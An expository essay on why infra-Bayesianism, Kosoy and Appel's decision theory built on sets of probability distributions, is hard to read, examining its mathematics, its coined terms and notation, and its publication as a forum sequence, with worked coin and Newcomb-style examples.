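Work on decision theory from before infra-Bayesianism suggests that updating would be difficult whichever rule Kosoy and Appel had chosen. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) conclude that there is in general no single right way to update a set of distributions, because the properties people want from an update can conflict. They prove their results for finite sets of outcomes and actions, so the conflict doesn't depend on infinite sets.

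In an example from Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. It could be guaranteed to match or guaranteed to differ. Either way, the second toss has a 0.5 chance of being heads, so a ticket that pays 1 for heads on that toss is a safe buy at 0.4. After seeing the first toss, however, the agent knows only that the second is certain to be heads or certain to be tails. The ticket's worst-case value drops to 0, whichever way the first toss went. An agent that updates each probability distribution separately will then refuse a ticket that it had planned to buy regardless of the first toss. It would do better to ignore that toss.

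Grünwald and Halpern imagine two games against a bookie to explain when an agent should condition each distribution separately. Doing so is correct if the bookie chooses a distribution after the agent makes its observation, but it can be a mistake if the bookie chooses before.

In the coin example, the second game lets Murphy switch environments after seeing the coin. On heads, Murphy can make the agent get 0 whichever answer it gives. On tails, Murphy picks REVERSE HEADS against an agent that says "tails", and the agent gets 0.5. The agent can then guarantee only 0.25 overall, and its answer on heads doesn't matter. So the agent that became indifferent after seeing heads was reasoning correctly about a more powerful opponent than the one it had planned for.

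Separate updating and advance planning agree under a condition called rectangularity, which roughly means that the set of environments contains every recombination of its members' parts. In the coin example, meeting this condition requires adding one environment that acts like COPY on heads and REVERSE HEADS on tails, and another that acts like REVERSE HEADS on heads and COPY on tails. The simple update then works, but the best guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because the agent no longer knows that the two branches are linked.

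That knowledge can be essential for a learner. Suppose Murphy picks a coin's bias once, at the start. The agent can estimate the bias from early flips and predict later ones. If the agent makes this set rectangular, Murphy can choose a new bias before every flip, and the agent can learn nothing about future flips from past ones. A theory of learning therefore can't assume rectangularity everywhere just to keep its update rule simple.

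Another option is to keep using sets of distributions but apply Bayes' rule to only some of their members and drop the rest. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamically consistent rules of this kind in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*. Which distributions the agent keeps depends on its preferences, what it has observed, and the decision it faces. In the coin example, an agent could stick to its plan by dropping COPY when it sees heads, since "tails" is the better answer in REVERSE HEADS. If it had planned to say "heads" on tails, it would have to drop REVERSE HEADS instead. This avoids a-measures, but the agent still has to consider the other branch when it decides which distributions to drop.

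In a later paper, *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff use "closure" to mean that an agent's preferences remain of the same type after an update. Bayesian preferences have this property because updating a single distribution gives another single distribution. Updating a credal set by the infra-Bayesian rule can produce something that is not a credal set, as the normalized coin example shows. Infradistributions are a larger class that is closed under this rule, which is the mathematical reason for introducing them.

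The infra-Bayesian update rule is also less novel than its notation suggests. Kosoy told Filan in the 2022 interview that an equivalent rule already existed in economics. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) presents its rules in 17 journal pages. According to Kosoy, it describes the update as an ordering of policies and does not use a-measures. The agent holds fixed what it would receive if the observed event had not happened, then compares complete plans that differ only where the event did happen. For the coin, this means comparing "always say tails" with "match the coin", both of which say "tails" on tails. Their values, 0.5 and 0.25, are already in the table of policies, so the agent can choose between them without calculating a scale or a value for b.

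The result depends on what the agent assumes about the branch that did not occur. Gilboa and Schmeidler favor assuming the best possible prize there. They consider this suitably pessimistic because everything still possible looks disappointing by comparison. In the coin example, this makes b equal to 0.5 in both environments. Both answers then have a worst case of 0.5, so the agent again has no reason to prefer the one it planned. To be dynamically consistent, the agent has to assume that it would have followed its actual plan in the other branch.

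The update rule can be stated in one sentence, which weakens the claim that it is inherently difficult. Kosoy and Appel added a way of representing beliefs that lets an agent update repeatedly without going back to compare complete plans. Kosoy also credits their work with connecting the rule to regret bounds and to problems involving predictors.

Someone commented under Demski's advertisement that the theory's learning guarantees required generalizing credal sets far enough to get a good update rule. Kosoy was not sure that this was true, and thought that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. An agent can avoid updating by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it. The agent in the coin example could decide always to say "tails". adamShimi explains that the update lets an agent work out its decisions as it goes along while still acting as the original plan would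 have required, though it still has to calculate the value of the other branches somehow.

Kosoy also said it was unclear how general infradistributions needed to be. Early work on learning suggested using a class narrower than credal sets, while physicalism seemed to work better with a different class that goes beyond them. A reader interested only in learning could therefore have skipped much of the most general theory, but in 2020 nobody could have said with confidence which parts those were.

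### Finite and infinite histories

When the possible outcomes are finite in number, the objects in the theory are points in ordinary space. adamShimi makes this simplification by looking only at histories up to some fixed length. A measure is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and an a-measure has one more number, b. Finding the worst-case value of a plan means multiplying each point's outcome numbers by the corresponding rewards, summing the results, adding b, and taking the smallest total across the points.

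In the coin example, the payment rule that applies can serve as the "outcome" after heads. COPY becomes the point (0.5, 0, 0.5) and REVERSE HEADS becomes (0, 0.5, 0.25), with b as the last coordinate. Saying "tails" earns 0 under COPY's rule and 1 under the other, so it corresponds to (0, 1, 1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives 0.5 for COPY and 0.75 for REVERSE HEADS, as before. A first course in linear algebra is enough to follow this calculation.

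Many of the conditions in the definition of an infradistribution are also easy to understand here. One requires the set to include every point that could be added without lowering any worst-case value. For example, the point (0.5, 0, 0.9) is always better for the agent than COPY's point, so Murphy would never choose it, and adding it leaves every worst-case value the same. Adding all such points gives each hypothesis a single standard form, which satisfies the requirement about duplicate hypotheses. The full definition also involves sa-measures, whose negative parts help with this standard form.

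Aryal and colleagues wrote a program that carries out the finite theory. It stores only the corner points of each set, because the worst case always occurs at a corner and the update never creates new corners. With a single a-measure, their agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent on four test problems. The program handles only finite outcomes, small numbers of hypotheses, and measures without negative parts, and it does not yet plan over several steps.

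Finite problems can still be large. Twenty observations with two possible results each produce 1,048,576 histories, and an a-measure assigns a number to each. For their slot-machine problems, Aryal and colleagues avoid this by recording only how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often it has won, since the order makes no difference. Having more histories increases computing time but doesn't make the ideas harder to understand.

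The advanced mathematics comes in with infinite histories, which the theory includes because a learner may go on acting indefinitely. Facts that are obvious in finite dimensions can then fail. For instance, suppose Murphy may choose any probability distribution over the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the agent's reward is 1 divided by the number that comes up. Murphy can push the expected reward arbitrarily close to 0 by favoring larger and larger numbers, but no distribution makes it exactly 0. The set of distributions therefore has no worst member, even though it is closed and convex. To exclude such cases, mathematicians assume the set is compact, which guarantees that any continuous function on it reaches its minimum.

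adamShimi names compactness, Banach spaces and functional analysis as things the general version requires. Banach spaces are spaces, often infinite-dimensional, that have a notion of length and no missing limit points, and functional analysis extends linear algebra to them. He knew too little of this to read the posts without going back and forth between "twenty Wikipedia pages". He could explain most of the conditions on infradistributions in plain terms, but admitted that he didn't know exactly where one of them, which involves compactness, was needed.

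In "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory", Vanessa and Diffractor extended the theory to non-compact spaces and discontinuous rewards. The post has eight proof sections, and they advised readers to ask for a walkthrough. A later technical post replaced the original section on topology because some of its results were wrong or concerned the wrong topology. That the theory's inventors made such mistakes suggests the material is difficult for anyone.

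The mathematics therefore explains some of the complaints better than others. Readers without functional analysis had little chance of following the general proofs, however well written. But the update rule, the definition of an infradistribution and the reason for using a-measures can all be taught with finite examples, and the opening post contains a good one. Gelb's later introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, also restricts its setting for simplicity. The posts present the general theory first, a choice that the mathematics did not require.

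### The nested sets of physicalism

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is harder, and restricting it to finite cases helps much less. A hypothesis in ordinary infra-Bayesianism describes what an agent will see when it acts, whereas a physicalist hypothesis describes the whole physical universe without reference to any particular observer. The agent then has to work out where it is in that universe by looking for places where its own program is running.

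As Kosoy explained the construction to Filan, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. The agent may be uncertain about those outputs because it hasn't run the programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running, based on whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output.

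If a lamp is on whenever a program outputs 1 and off whenever it outputs 0, the universe is running the program. If the lamp behaves the same way for both outputs, nothing in the world depends on the program, and the agent has no grounds for saying that the program is running. If the output only changes how likely the lamp is to be on, the program is running with some intermediate probability.

To express this, the theory has to refer to sets of possible outputs as well as to the outputs themselves, since a physical state may settle what some programs output and leave others open. Matolcsi found that the theory's standard building blocks were nested five levels deep. The table shows how they build up when there are just three programs, each of which outputs 0 or 1:

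| Level | Object | With three programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complete list of every program's output | 8 possible lists |
| 2 | A set of such lists | 256 possible sets |
| 3 | A probability distribution over those sets | 256 probabilities |
| 4 | A convex set of such distributions | A region in a space of that size |
| 5 | A probability distribution over those convex sets | A prior over such regions |

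With eight programs, there are 256 lists and about 10^77 sets of lists. The table leaves out the physical states, which every hypothesis also has to describe.

Matolcsi found these objects very hard to visualize, and wrote that calculating even the simplest toy example was a huge struggle. The difficulty comes from the number of layers, all of which a reader has to keep track of even when each is finite. A lack of training is an unlikely explanation, because his background was in pure mathematics. The update rule isn't the cause either, because physicalism doesn't use one. Kosoy told Filan that the agent instead settles on a policy in advance.

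This degree of nesting may help explain why the physicalism post at first drew no comments. But it can't be why people gave up on the first posts of the original sequence, which came out more than a year earlier and are far less nested. Matolcsi also questioned whether the nesting was necessary. He thought someone should at least try to develop a less complicated theory. Physicalism's main problem is how an agent inside the universe should judge which account of the universe is simplest, and he saw no strong reason to expect that only infra-Bayesian tools could solve it.

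## The case that the terms and notation are at fault

Kosoy and Appel had limited control over how hard their mathematics was, but they chose its names, its symbols and the order of its definitions. "Basic Inframeasure Theory", the first technical post in the original sequence, is a good place to judge those choices because it introduces most of the theory's vocabulary. They assume that readers know topology and linear algebra, and explain the functional analysis as they go. They put a list of notation before the mathematics and suggest keeping it open in a second browser tab.

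### The sa-measure

The first definition in the post is that of the sa-measure, a pair (m, b). Here m is a signed measure, which gives each outcome an amount that may be negative, and b is a number. The pair is an sa-measure if

b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0,

where m⁻(1) is the total of the negative amounts in m. With two outcomes, let m be (0.7, −0.2) and b be 0.3. The negative amounts total −0.2, and 0.3 − 0.2 is 0.1, so this is an sa-measure. It isn't an a-measure, because an a-measure has no negative amounts. If b were only 0.1, the sum would be −0.1 and the pair would not even be an sa-measure.

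The condition ensures that no plan gets a negative value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the worst case for the example pair is a reward of 0 on the first outcome and 1 on the second, which gives 0 − 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.1. This reason appears in the post only after the definition, in a proposition about "positive functionals". Neither the definition nor the notation list explains what "sa" stands for.

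Later in the post, Kosoy and Appel require the minimal points of an infradistribution to be a-measures. A point is minimal if it is not the sum of another point in the set and a nonzero sa-measure. The minimal points alone determine every worst-case value. One reader therefore asked why the theory needed sa-measures at all.

Appel answered that sa-measures give a clean way to describe all the points that make no difference to the agent. For example, adding the sa-measure with amounts (−0.3, 0) and a b of 0.3 to the a-measure with amounts (0.5, 0.5) and a b of 0 produces another a-measure, with amounts (0.2, 0.5) and a b of 0.3. The new point has 0.3 less measure on the first outcome and a guaranteed 0.3 more. No reward exceeds 1, so the new point is never worse for the agent than the old one, and including it leaves every worst-case value the same. Adding an a-measure to the old point could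 never produce the new one, because that can't lower the first amount.

Adding all such points to a set gives what Kosoy and Appel call its upper completion. This standard form removes duplicate hypotheses, and they proved that any two different closed, convex sets of this kind assign different values to at least one plan. If they had added only a-measures, the sets with and without the new point would count as different hypotheses, even though an agent would behave identically under both.

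This justifies sa-measures given the post's other choices, but Appel acknowledged that other choices were possible. Adding only a-measures would suit a theory in which rewards could take any value from 0 upward, but Appel thought such a theory would have no natural best reward to rescale to 1. Appel recalled that the two of them had switched opinions about three times on which version to use.

They switched again in "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory", about four months after the first post. Rewards there can be any bounded numbers, positive or negative, so exchanging measure for a guarantee can now hurt the agent. If the first outcome has a reward of 2, then 0.3 of its measure is worth 0.6, twice the guaranteed 0.3. Only an increase in b can never hurt the agent. Sa-measures therefore drop out of the definition, and an infradistribution becomes a set of a-measures. Appel made this change only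 after trying for a month to make the old version work well with the theory's newer operations.

The term "sa-measure" therefore had a purpose, but only under a convention about rewards that its inventors soon dropped. It is harder to defend introducing newcomers to sa-measures before a-measures, as the first technical post does. adamShimi thought the step from a-measures to sa-measures mattered mostly for the mathematics and less for the intuitions. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy called the extra machinery "just a technicality".

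### Two definitions of an infradistribution

Kosoy and Appel define an infradistribution as a set of sa-measures that meets seven numbered conditions, the sixth of which has two versions. Later in the post, they prove that every infradistribution corresponds to exactly one functional, which is a rule for turning a plan's rewards into a value. The table shows how the post matches the conditions on the set to properties of the functional.

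| Condition on the set | Meaning | Property of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nonempty | The set has at least one member | No separate property |
| 2. Closed | The set includes its boundary | No separate property |
| 3. Convex | Any mixture of members is a member | Concave |
| 4. Upper-complete | Adding an sa-measure to a member gives another member | Value of minus infinity if any reward is outside 0 to 1 |
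| 5. Positive minimal points | Every minimal point is an a-measure | Monotone |
| 6a. Bounded minimal points | The scales of the minimal points have an upper limit | Limited steepness |
| 6b. Weakly bounded minimal points | The values change in a uniformly continuous way | Uniformly continuous |
| 7. Normalized | A certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 1 is worth 1 | The same |

Every infradistribution must meet 6b. Those that also meet the stronger condition 6a are "bounded".

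The definition by functionals is shorter. For rewards between 0 and 1, a rule for computing values is an infradistribution if it has these properties:

- It is monotone, so raising a reward never lowers the value.
- It is concave, so a mixture of two sets of rewards is worth at least as much as the same mixture of their values.
- It is uniformly continuous, so small changes in the rewards make only small changes in the value.
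- It gives a value of 0 to a certain reward of 0, and 1 to a certain reward of 1.

An ordinary probability distribution also has these properties, but it is linear, which means that the value of a mixture equals the same mixture of the values. Half a ticket for rain plus half a ticket for dry weather always pays 0.5, and under any single distribution this is also the average of the two tickets' values. But when the chance of rain lies anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6, the tickets' worst-case values are 0.2 and 0.4, which average only 0.3. An infradistribution allows this gap because it is concave rather than linear, and this is its only essential difference from a probability distribution.

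The functional definition also makes a simple job of the earlier coin example, in which the agent sees heads and doesn't know whether COPY or REVERSE HEADS determines its reward. Let x be the reward that its answer brings under COPY, and y the reward under REVERSE HEADS. After the update and the rescaling, the agent's infradistribution is the rule

value = the smaller of x + 0.5 and y.

Saying "tails" earns 0 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS, so its value is 0.5. Saying "heads" earns 1 and 0, so its value is 0. These values match the results from a-measures. A reader can check the properties quickly. Raising x or y can't lower the smaller number, and the smaller of two linear expressions is concave. The value never changes by more than the largest change in a reward. If both rewards are 0, the value is 0, the smaller of 0.5 and 0. If both are 1, the value is 1, the smaller of 1.5 and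 1. In the other definition, the same infradistribution is an unbounded region of three-dimensional space.

The update rule is simpler in this form too. Let V be the value of a complete plan before the update, including its rewards on the branch that did not occur. Let V₀ be the value of the plan if every reward after the observation were 0, and V₁ its value if they were all 1. Then

updated value = (V − V₀) / (V₁ − V₀).

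For the coin, V₀ is 0.25 and V₁ is 0.75. The plan of always saying "tails" has a V of 0.5, so its updated value is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. This calculation doesn't use a-measures.

The post itself contains signs that this definition should have come sooner. Conditions 6b and 7 on the set already refer to the values that the rule produces. When Kosoy and Appel introduce 6b, they say they can't explain the reason for it until they reach the functional version. They also write that most ideas carried over from probability theory are most naturally defined with functionals first. One of their results is that mixing several infradistributions and then relabeling the outcomes gives the same answer as relabeling first. They describe the proof as quite difficult with sets, but it takes a couple of lines with functionals. Kosoy told Filan that the functional view was more elegant.

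Starting with functionals would have made it harder to see where a plan's value comes from, though. A functional gives only the value, while a set also contains the point that produces it, which is the worst one, picked by Murphy. Sets can also be easier to compute with, and the program by Aryal and colleagues stores their corner points. Kosoy advised Filan's listeners to think of convex sets of probability distributions if they just wanted the basic intuition. It would probably have been most helpful to introduce credal sets first, then the functional definition, and to leave sa-measures to the proofs. Readers could then have checked an example of an infradistribution before learning any functional analysis, which they would still have needed to follow the proof that the two definitions agree.

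Nobody has tested whether removing the coined terms would have kept more people reading. One podcast listener had to pause the episode to look things up, and another listener replied with explanations of convex sets and convex cones. Both are standard mathematical terms, so removing the coined terms would not have solved the first listener's problem.

### Coined and established terms

Many of the theory's ideas already had names in the field of imprecise probability. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* introduces the field through betting prices. A gamble assigns a reward to each possible outcome, and its lower prevision is the highest price an agent would pay for it. For the rain ticket, whose chance of paying out is between 0.2 and 0.6, the lower prevision is 0.2. If an agent's buying and selling prices are always equal, its previsions are linear and correspond to an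 ordinary probability distribution.

Wheeler also explains why the field starts from gambles and not from the probabilities of events. Two lower previsions can match on every event and still differ on the value of a gamble. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or rainy, in that order. One agent knows only that each chance lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Another considers just three distributions and their mixtures: (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Both agents have the same lowest and highest chances for every event. But a ticket that pays 1 for sun, 0 for cloud and 0.5 for rain has a worst-case value of 0.35 for the first agent and 0.4 for the second, because only the first allows for (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). A rule that gives every gamble a value can capture this difference, which a list of probability intervals can't. The functional definition of an infradistribution also starts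 from the values of gambles.

The table pairs some of the sequence's terms with their nearest established equivalents.

| Term in the sequence | Nearest established term | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp infradistribution | Credal set, or lower prevision | Exact for finitely many outcomes; otherwise the credal set must also be compact |
| Infradistribution | Credal set, or lower prevision | Not exact, because infradistributions are more general |
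| Infrakernel | Markov kernel, which assigns a probability distribution to each input | An analogy, because an infrakernel assigns an infradistribution |
| Murphy | The opponent in a zero-sum game | Exact if the agent chooses its whole plan first |
| Planning against Murphy | Maxmin expected utility, or Γ-maximin | Exact for credal sets |
| Nirvana trick | The convention that the minimum of an empty set is infinity | Exact for the version with infinite reward |

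"Crisp infradistribution" is the clearest case of a new name for something old. The general term, "infradistribution", is easier to justify because the older terms don't fit the rule from the coin example. Even with the rewards halved, saying "tails" keeps its value of 0.5. That value includes rewards from the branch that did not occur, so it isn't a buying price. An agent that treated it as one would pay 0.5 for something that never brings more than 0.5. Calling the value a lower prevision would mislead readers who already knew that term as a buying price.

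Readers would have learned more about the theory from the established name for Murphy. Kosoy told Filan that an infra-Bayesian agent trivially performs optimally in zero-sum games, because it already imagines itself playing one. But "Murphy" is short and easy to remember, and imagined opponents are common in this field. In Wheeler's retelling of the classic argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, an opponent decides whether the agent must buy or sell at the prices it has named.

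"Nirvana" was originally the name of an idea that Kosoy called ad hoc. Kosoy and Appel later noticed that a hypothesis could express the same thing by assigning an empty set of distributions to an event it rules out. Murphy then has nothing to choose from, and by convention the minimum is infinite. Filan thought infinite reward seemed like a hack and the empty set expressed impossibility more naturally. A plainer name such as "impossible event" would fit this version well, but Kosoy and Appel had not yet found it when they published the first posts.

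Familiar terms with new meanings are a worse problem than unfamiliar terms. In the sequence, a "belief function" takes a policy and returns a set of a-measures over the histories that policy could lead to. In imprecise probability, the phrase already referred to a function from Dempster–Shafer theory that gives each event a degree of support, so a specialist could easily start reading with the wrong definition in mind.

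The definition also depends on several other new terms, three of which adamShimi explains before getting to belief functions. An "o-history" is a sequence of observations and actions that ends with an observation. A "partial policy" chooses actions for some of these histories, and its "outcome set" contains the histories at which it stops. Readers also need to know the definition of an a-measure from the previous post. adamShimi found it confusing that the post on belief functions never explicitly says that the sets these functions return are infradistributions under certain conditions. A reader could therefore learn about infradistributions, the main object of one post, and not recognize them in the next.

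### Why the theory has its own vocabulary

Kosoy and Appel wrote in "Basic Inframeasure Theory" that they learned of the existing work on imprecise probability and nonlinear expectations after developing the ideas independently. According to adamShimi, they heard about the main books, by Peter Walley and Shige Peng, only after finishing most of their research. In a slightly different account to Filan, Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as built on imprecise probability, but recalled having read little about the subject at the start and probably having heard only a vague version of the general idea. Either way, the two developed most of the theory without the established vocabulary.

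This explains where the terms came from, but not why the authors kept them. By August 2020 they knew about the earlier work and mentioned it in the post. They could have added a table of equivalents then, or used "credal set" for the simplest case. The main drawback of doing neither was that readers had a harder time finding help elsewhere. Someone who searches for "credal set" or "lower prevision" will find textbooks and decades of papers, while in 2020 a search for "infradistribution" could lead only back to the sequence.

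The established terms wouldn't necessarily have been easier for a newcomer. Wheeler wrote an introduction to imprecise probability because the theory can be difficult for people new to it. Wheeler writes that the basic idea is at least 150 years old, but that the mature theory took full form only in the last 30 years, and that specialists explain many of their shared fundamental ideas only indirectly, over years of work with students and colleagues. LessWrong readers who knew ordinary probability but not this field would have had to learn "gamble", "prevision" and "coherence" instead of the sequence's own terms. The standard names would have helped specialists most, and nothing suggests that specialists were a large share of the people who gave up.

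### Thirty entries of notation

The notation list in "Basic Inframeasure Theory" has 30 entries. About a third are ordinary mathematical notation, such as the symbols for a distance, the closure of a set and the space of probability distributions. The rest are specific to the theory or the post. The list in "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" has nearly 50 entries.

A long list of symbols isn't necessarily a fault, since the alternative may be a text that uses the same symbols without explaining them. But some symbols on the shorter list have two meanings. The letter λ is usually the scale of an a-measure, but near the end of the post it also introduces functions, as in computer science. In the discussion of relabeling, g is a map from one set of outcomes to another, while in the discussion of updating it is the reward on the branch that did not occur. The list mentions both double uses and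 leaves readers to tell the meanings apart from context. Readers who already follow the argument can do this, but it makes the post harder for those who are lost.

The minus sign in the definition of an sa-measure can cause a more serious misreading. Mathematicians usually split a signed measure into two positive parts and subtract one from the other, so that (0.7, −0.2) becomes (0.7, 0) minus (0, 0.2). Kosoy and Appel instead add a positive part and a negative part, so m⁻ is negative. A reader who assumes the usual convention will misread the condition b + m⁻(1) ≥ 0. If b is 0.1, this reader calculates 0.1 + 0.2 instead of 0.1 − 0.2 and accepts a pair that the definition rules out. The misread condition would accept every pair in which b is not negative.

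One reader said they were very confused by the definition of a positive functional and the proposition that used it. Appel agreed that the minus sign should follow the usual convention, but said that changing it might be painful because the proof pages were so slow to edit. Appel also explained how the post's definition of a positive functional fitted with Wikipedia's, and why the functions were linear. The reader had to deal with all three problems at once, though only the sign was purely a matter of notation.

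The post's numbered definitions now begin with Definition 2. Definition 1 specified a way of measuring the distance between two measures. A reader found that the first proposition was false under that definition, and the authors deleted it after deciding that a different notion of closeness suited the theory better. A careful early reader who got stuck on the proposition had therefore found a real mistake. The counterexample used the cube root of x as the reward. A signed measure with 100 at the point 0.000001 and −100 at 0 had an old distance from zero of only 0.0001, but it gives the cube-root reward a total of 100 × 0.01, or 1. Moving the two points closer together and increasing the amounts can shrink the distance further while the total stays at 1, so a tiny change in the measure could produce a large change in value.

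The meaning of "infradistribution" changed during the sequence. A later post, which allowed rewards outside the range from 0 to 1, also changed the meanings of "upper completion" and "minimal point". The same post includes a request for advice on whether a hypothesis with a smaller set should rank above or below one with a larger set. Domain theory, a branch of mathematics used in computer science, ranks the more informative hypothesis higher, which here is the one with the smaller set. Kosoy preferred the opposite order because it matched the usual symbols of lattice theory. Both orders followed an existing standard, so either would look backward to some readers. Anyone reading the posts in order had to keep track of these changes as well as the mathematics.

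### What the names do well

New objects need names, and "infradistribution" is much shorter than "a concave, monotone, uniformly continuous and normalized functional". The prefix is also used systematically. An infrakernel is like a Markov kernel, except that it assigns infradistributions instead of probability distributions. For example, a Markov kernel might assign each income a probability distribution over house sizes, and an infrakernel would assign each income an infradistribution over them. The optimistic counterpart of an infradistribution, in which the best case counts, is called an "ultradistribution". Operations that carry over from probability theory keep their standard names, such as "pushforward" and "product".

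The analogy with ordinary probability often holds. In the post's version of Bayes' theorem, updating a weighted mixture of infradistributions gives the same result as updating each one separately and then reweighting them. Each new weight depends on the old weight and on the infradistribution's counterpart of the probability of the observation. If every infradistribution is an ordinary probability distribution, this is Bayes' rule. A reader who knows the ordinary theorem can therefore guess the new one from its name.

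But a familiar name can also hide a difference. The product of two independent probability distributions is the same in either order, but for infradistributions the order matters. Suppose one coin is fair, Murphy decides how another lands, and a ticket pays 1 if they match. The ticket is worth 0.5 if Murphy has to choose before the fair coin lands, and 0 if Murphy chooses afterward. The two cases correspond to the two possible products of the same pair of infradistributions. Kosoy and Appel note that the order matters, but the post gives no such example, and a reader who relies on the analogy with ordinary probability could easily miss the difference.

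### Studies of jargon and equations

Researchers in other fields have used citations to measure whether jargon and equations put readers off. In *Specialized Terminology Reduces the Number of Citations of Scientific Papers*, Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined 21,486 articles about cave research, which brings together several disciplines. Articles with a higher proportion of jargon in their titles and abstracts tended to get fewer citations.

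*Heavy Use of Equations Impedes Communication Among Biologists* (Fawcett and Higginson, 2012) examined 649 papers on ecology and evolution published in three journals in 1998. Each additional equation per page of the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations overall and 35% fewer from nontheoretical papers. Equations in an appendix had no such association.

Fernandes (2012) objected in a letter to the same journal that these results did not show that equations caused the lower citation counts. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015) argued in *Are Physicists Afraid of Mathematics?* that the pattern in biology came from the way Fawcett and Higginson had plotted their data, and they saw no such pattern in a leading physics journal. Higginson and Fawcett replied in 2016 that their conclusion rested on a statistical analysis, not on a plot. They applied a similar analysis to the physics data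 and found that papers dense with equations also got fewer citations.

These studies make it plausible that the sequence's terms and notation put off some readers, but they can't show how many. Citations don't measure understanding, and a narrow, difficult subject may lead to both more jargon and fewer potential readers. The result about appendices is probably the most relevant. Kosoy and Appel had already moved their proofs into separate posts, which work much like appendices, but they left sa-measures and the seven conditions in the main text.

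## The case that publication as a forum sequence is at fault

Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism while they were still working it out. They explain in the opening post that the project began as a plan for one short post. Appel wanted to bring together Kosoy's scattered posts about "incomplete models", an earlier form of the idea. But the mathematical details didn't work out, and Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases. They had been working on it for five months when the sequence appeared.

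The opening post also lists topics for future posts, including game theory and bandits, and invites readers with the right mathematical skills to join the research. The sequence was therefore a lesson, a record of results and a call for collaborators. One commenter thought it was meant to secure public credit for having the ideas first, though Kosoy and Appel didn't give this as a reason. A record of results has to include every condition that a proof uses, most of which a lesson can leave out.

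### The Nirvana trick

The Nirvana trick changed more after publication than any other device. It gives the agent an enormous reward, called Nirvana, for acting against a predictor's prediction, so Murphy picks an environment where the prediction is correct.

A reader of the second post asked how this applied to Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem about someone stranded in a desert. A driver will take the hitchhiker to the city only if the driver expects to be paid on arrival. One of the theory's authors replied with a full calculation. The driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, and the hitchhiker's utility is 0.5 for surviving without paying, 0.4 for surviving and paying, and 0 for dying. Once the hitchhiker has reached the city, the values before rescaling are:

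| Value of Nirvana | Choice | Driver expected payment | Driver expected no payment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.396 |
| 100 | Refuse | 0.99 × 100 = 99 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | Pay | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Refuse | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.005 |

When Nirvana is worth 100, Murphy avoids wrong expectations and paying is clearly better. When it is worth only 1, Murphy does more harm by picking the wrong expectation for a hitchhiker who pays, because this leaves the hitchhiker a 1% chance of reaching the city and collecting the reward. Paying is still slightly better, but the author warned that the agent would choose wrongly in some similar problems.

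Kosoy and Appel could therefore use either infinite reward, which covers more problems, or a reward of 1 forever, which makes the mathematics neater. They chose infinite reward for the third post, *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, and say at least five times in it that the other option would be simpler or more elegant.

Even an infinite reward for proving a prediction wrong fails against some perfect predictors. In Transparent Newcomb, one box always holds 1 dollar. A predictor puts 100 dollars in a second, transparent box if it expects the agent to take only that box on finding it full. Suppose the agent would do that, but would take both boxes if the transparent one were empty. Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes in either case. The transparent box is then empty, so the agent takes both and gets 1 dollar. Because it never sees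 a full box, it cannot prove the prediction wrong and reach Nirvana.

If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, the agent occasionally finds the box full, and the trick works again. Kosoy and Appel introduced "surmeasures" to cover the perfect predictor as well. A surmeasure can mark an outcome as possible even though its probability is zero. Three of the post's 33 numbered definitions set up this idea.

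By April 2021 they had a better account of the Nirvana trick. They started from a hypothesis about the whole world, including the agent, and translated it in the most obvious way into a hypothesis about what the agent will see if it follows a given policy. This translation produced the trick automatically. Appel later wrote that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from the most elegant version of the mathematics.

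The April 2021 post also calls *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* "somewhat embarrassing". It attributes that post's many conditions and hacks to writing it up as soon as possible, without waiting for the theory to become elegant. This is good evidence that early publication made at least one post harder to read than it had to be. But the same passage says that *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which came out on the same day, had held up quite well. An equally early preprint would have had the same hacks, so the problem was the timing more than the forum.

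### Definitions before reasons

One reader of *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* thanked the authors for a "heroic write-up" but found it hard to navigate because they had little sense of where the definitions were heading. They wanted to know what the theory made possible so they could see how each definition fit into the argument. They had correctly guessed that the theory was for cases in which no hypothesis describes the true environment exactly, but still asked what an infra-Bayesian agent does in such cases.

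An author's one-paragraph answer was that the agent learns properties of the world and eventually does at least as well as each true property guarantees.

This answer comes near the end of the post itself. Learnability is Definition 31 of 33. Dynamic consistency, which means that an agent still agrees with its earlier plan after updating, appears only after 28 definitions, even though Kosoy and Appel introduce it as "the first, most basic thing we want". In a separate comment, someone asked what N meant in Definition 20, then remembered that it stood for Nirvana, the subject of Definition 1.

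The conditions on belief functions are presented in a similar order. There are nine general conditions, plus two for special types of hypothesis. The ninth, Hausdorff continuity, needs three definitions. Roughly, it requires that a change in what the agent would do in the very distant future have little effect on the present. It allows a predictor that fills a box if it expects the agent to take only one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but rules out a predictor that requires this in every future round. Kosoy and Appel give this helpful example after the formal statement, and only then explain that they need the condition to prove that a best policy exists. A plain-language summary comes after all eleven conditions, though putting it first would have taken almost no work.

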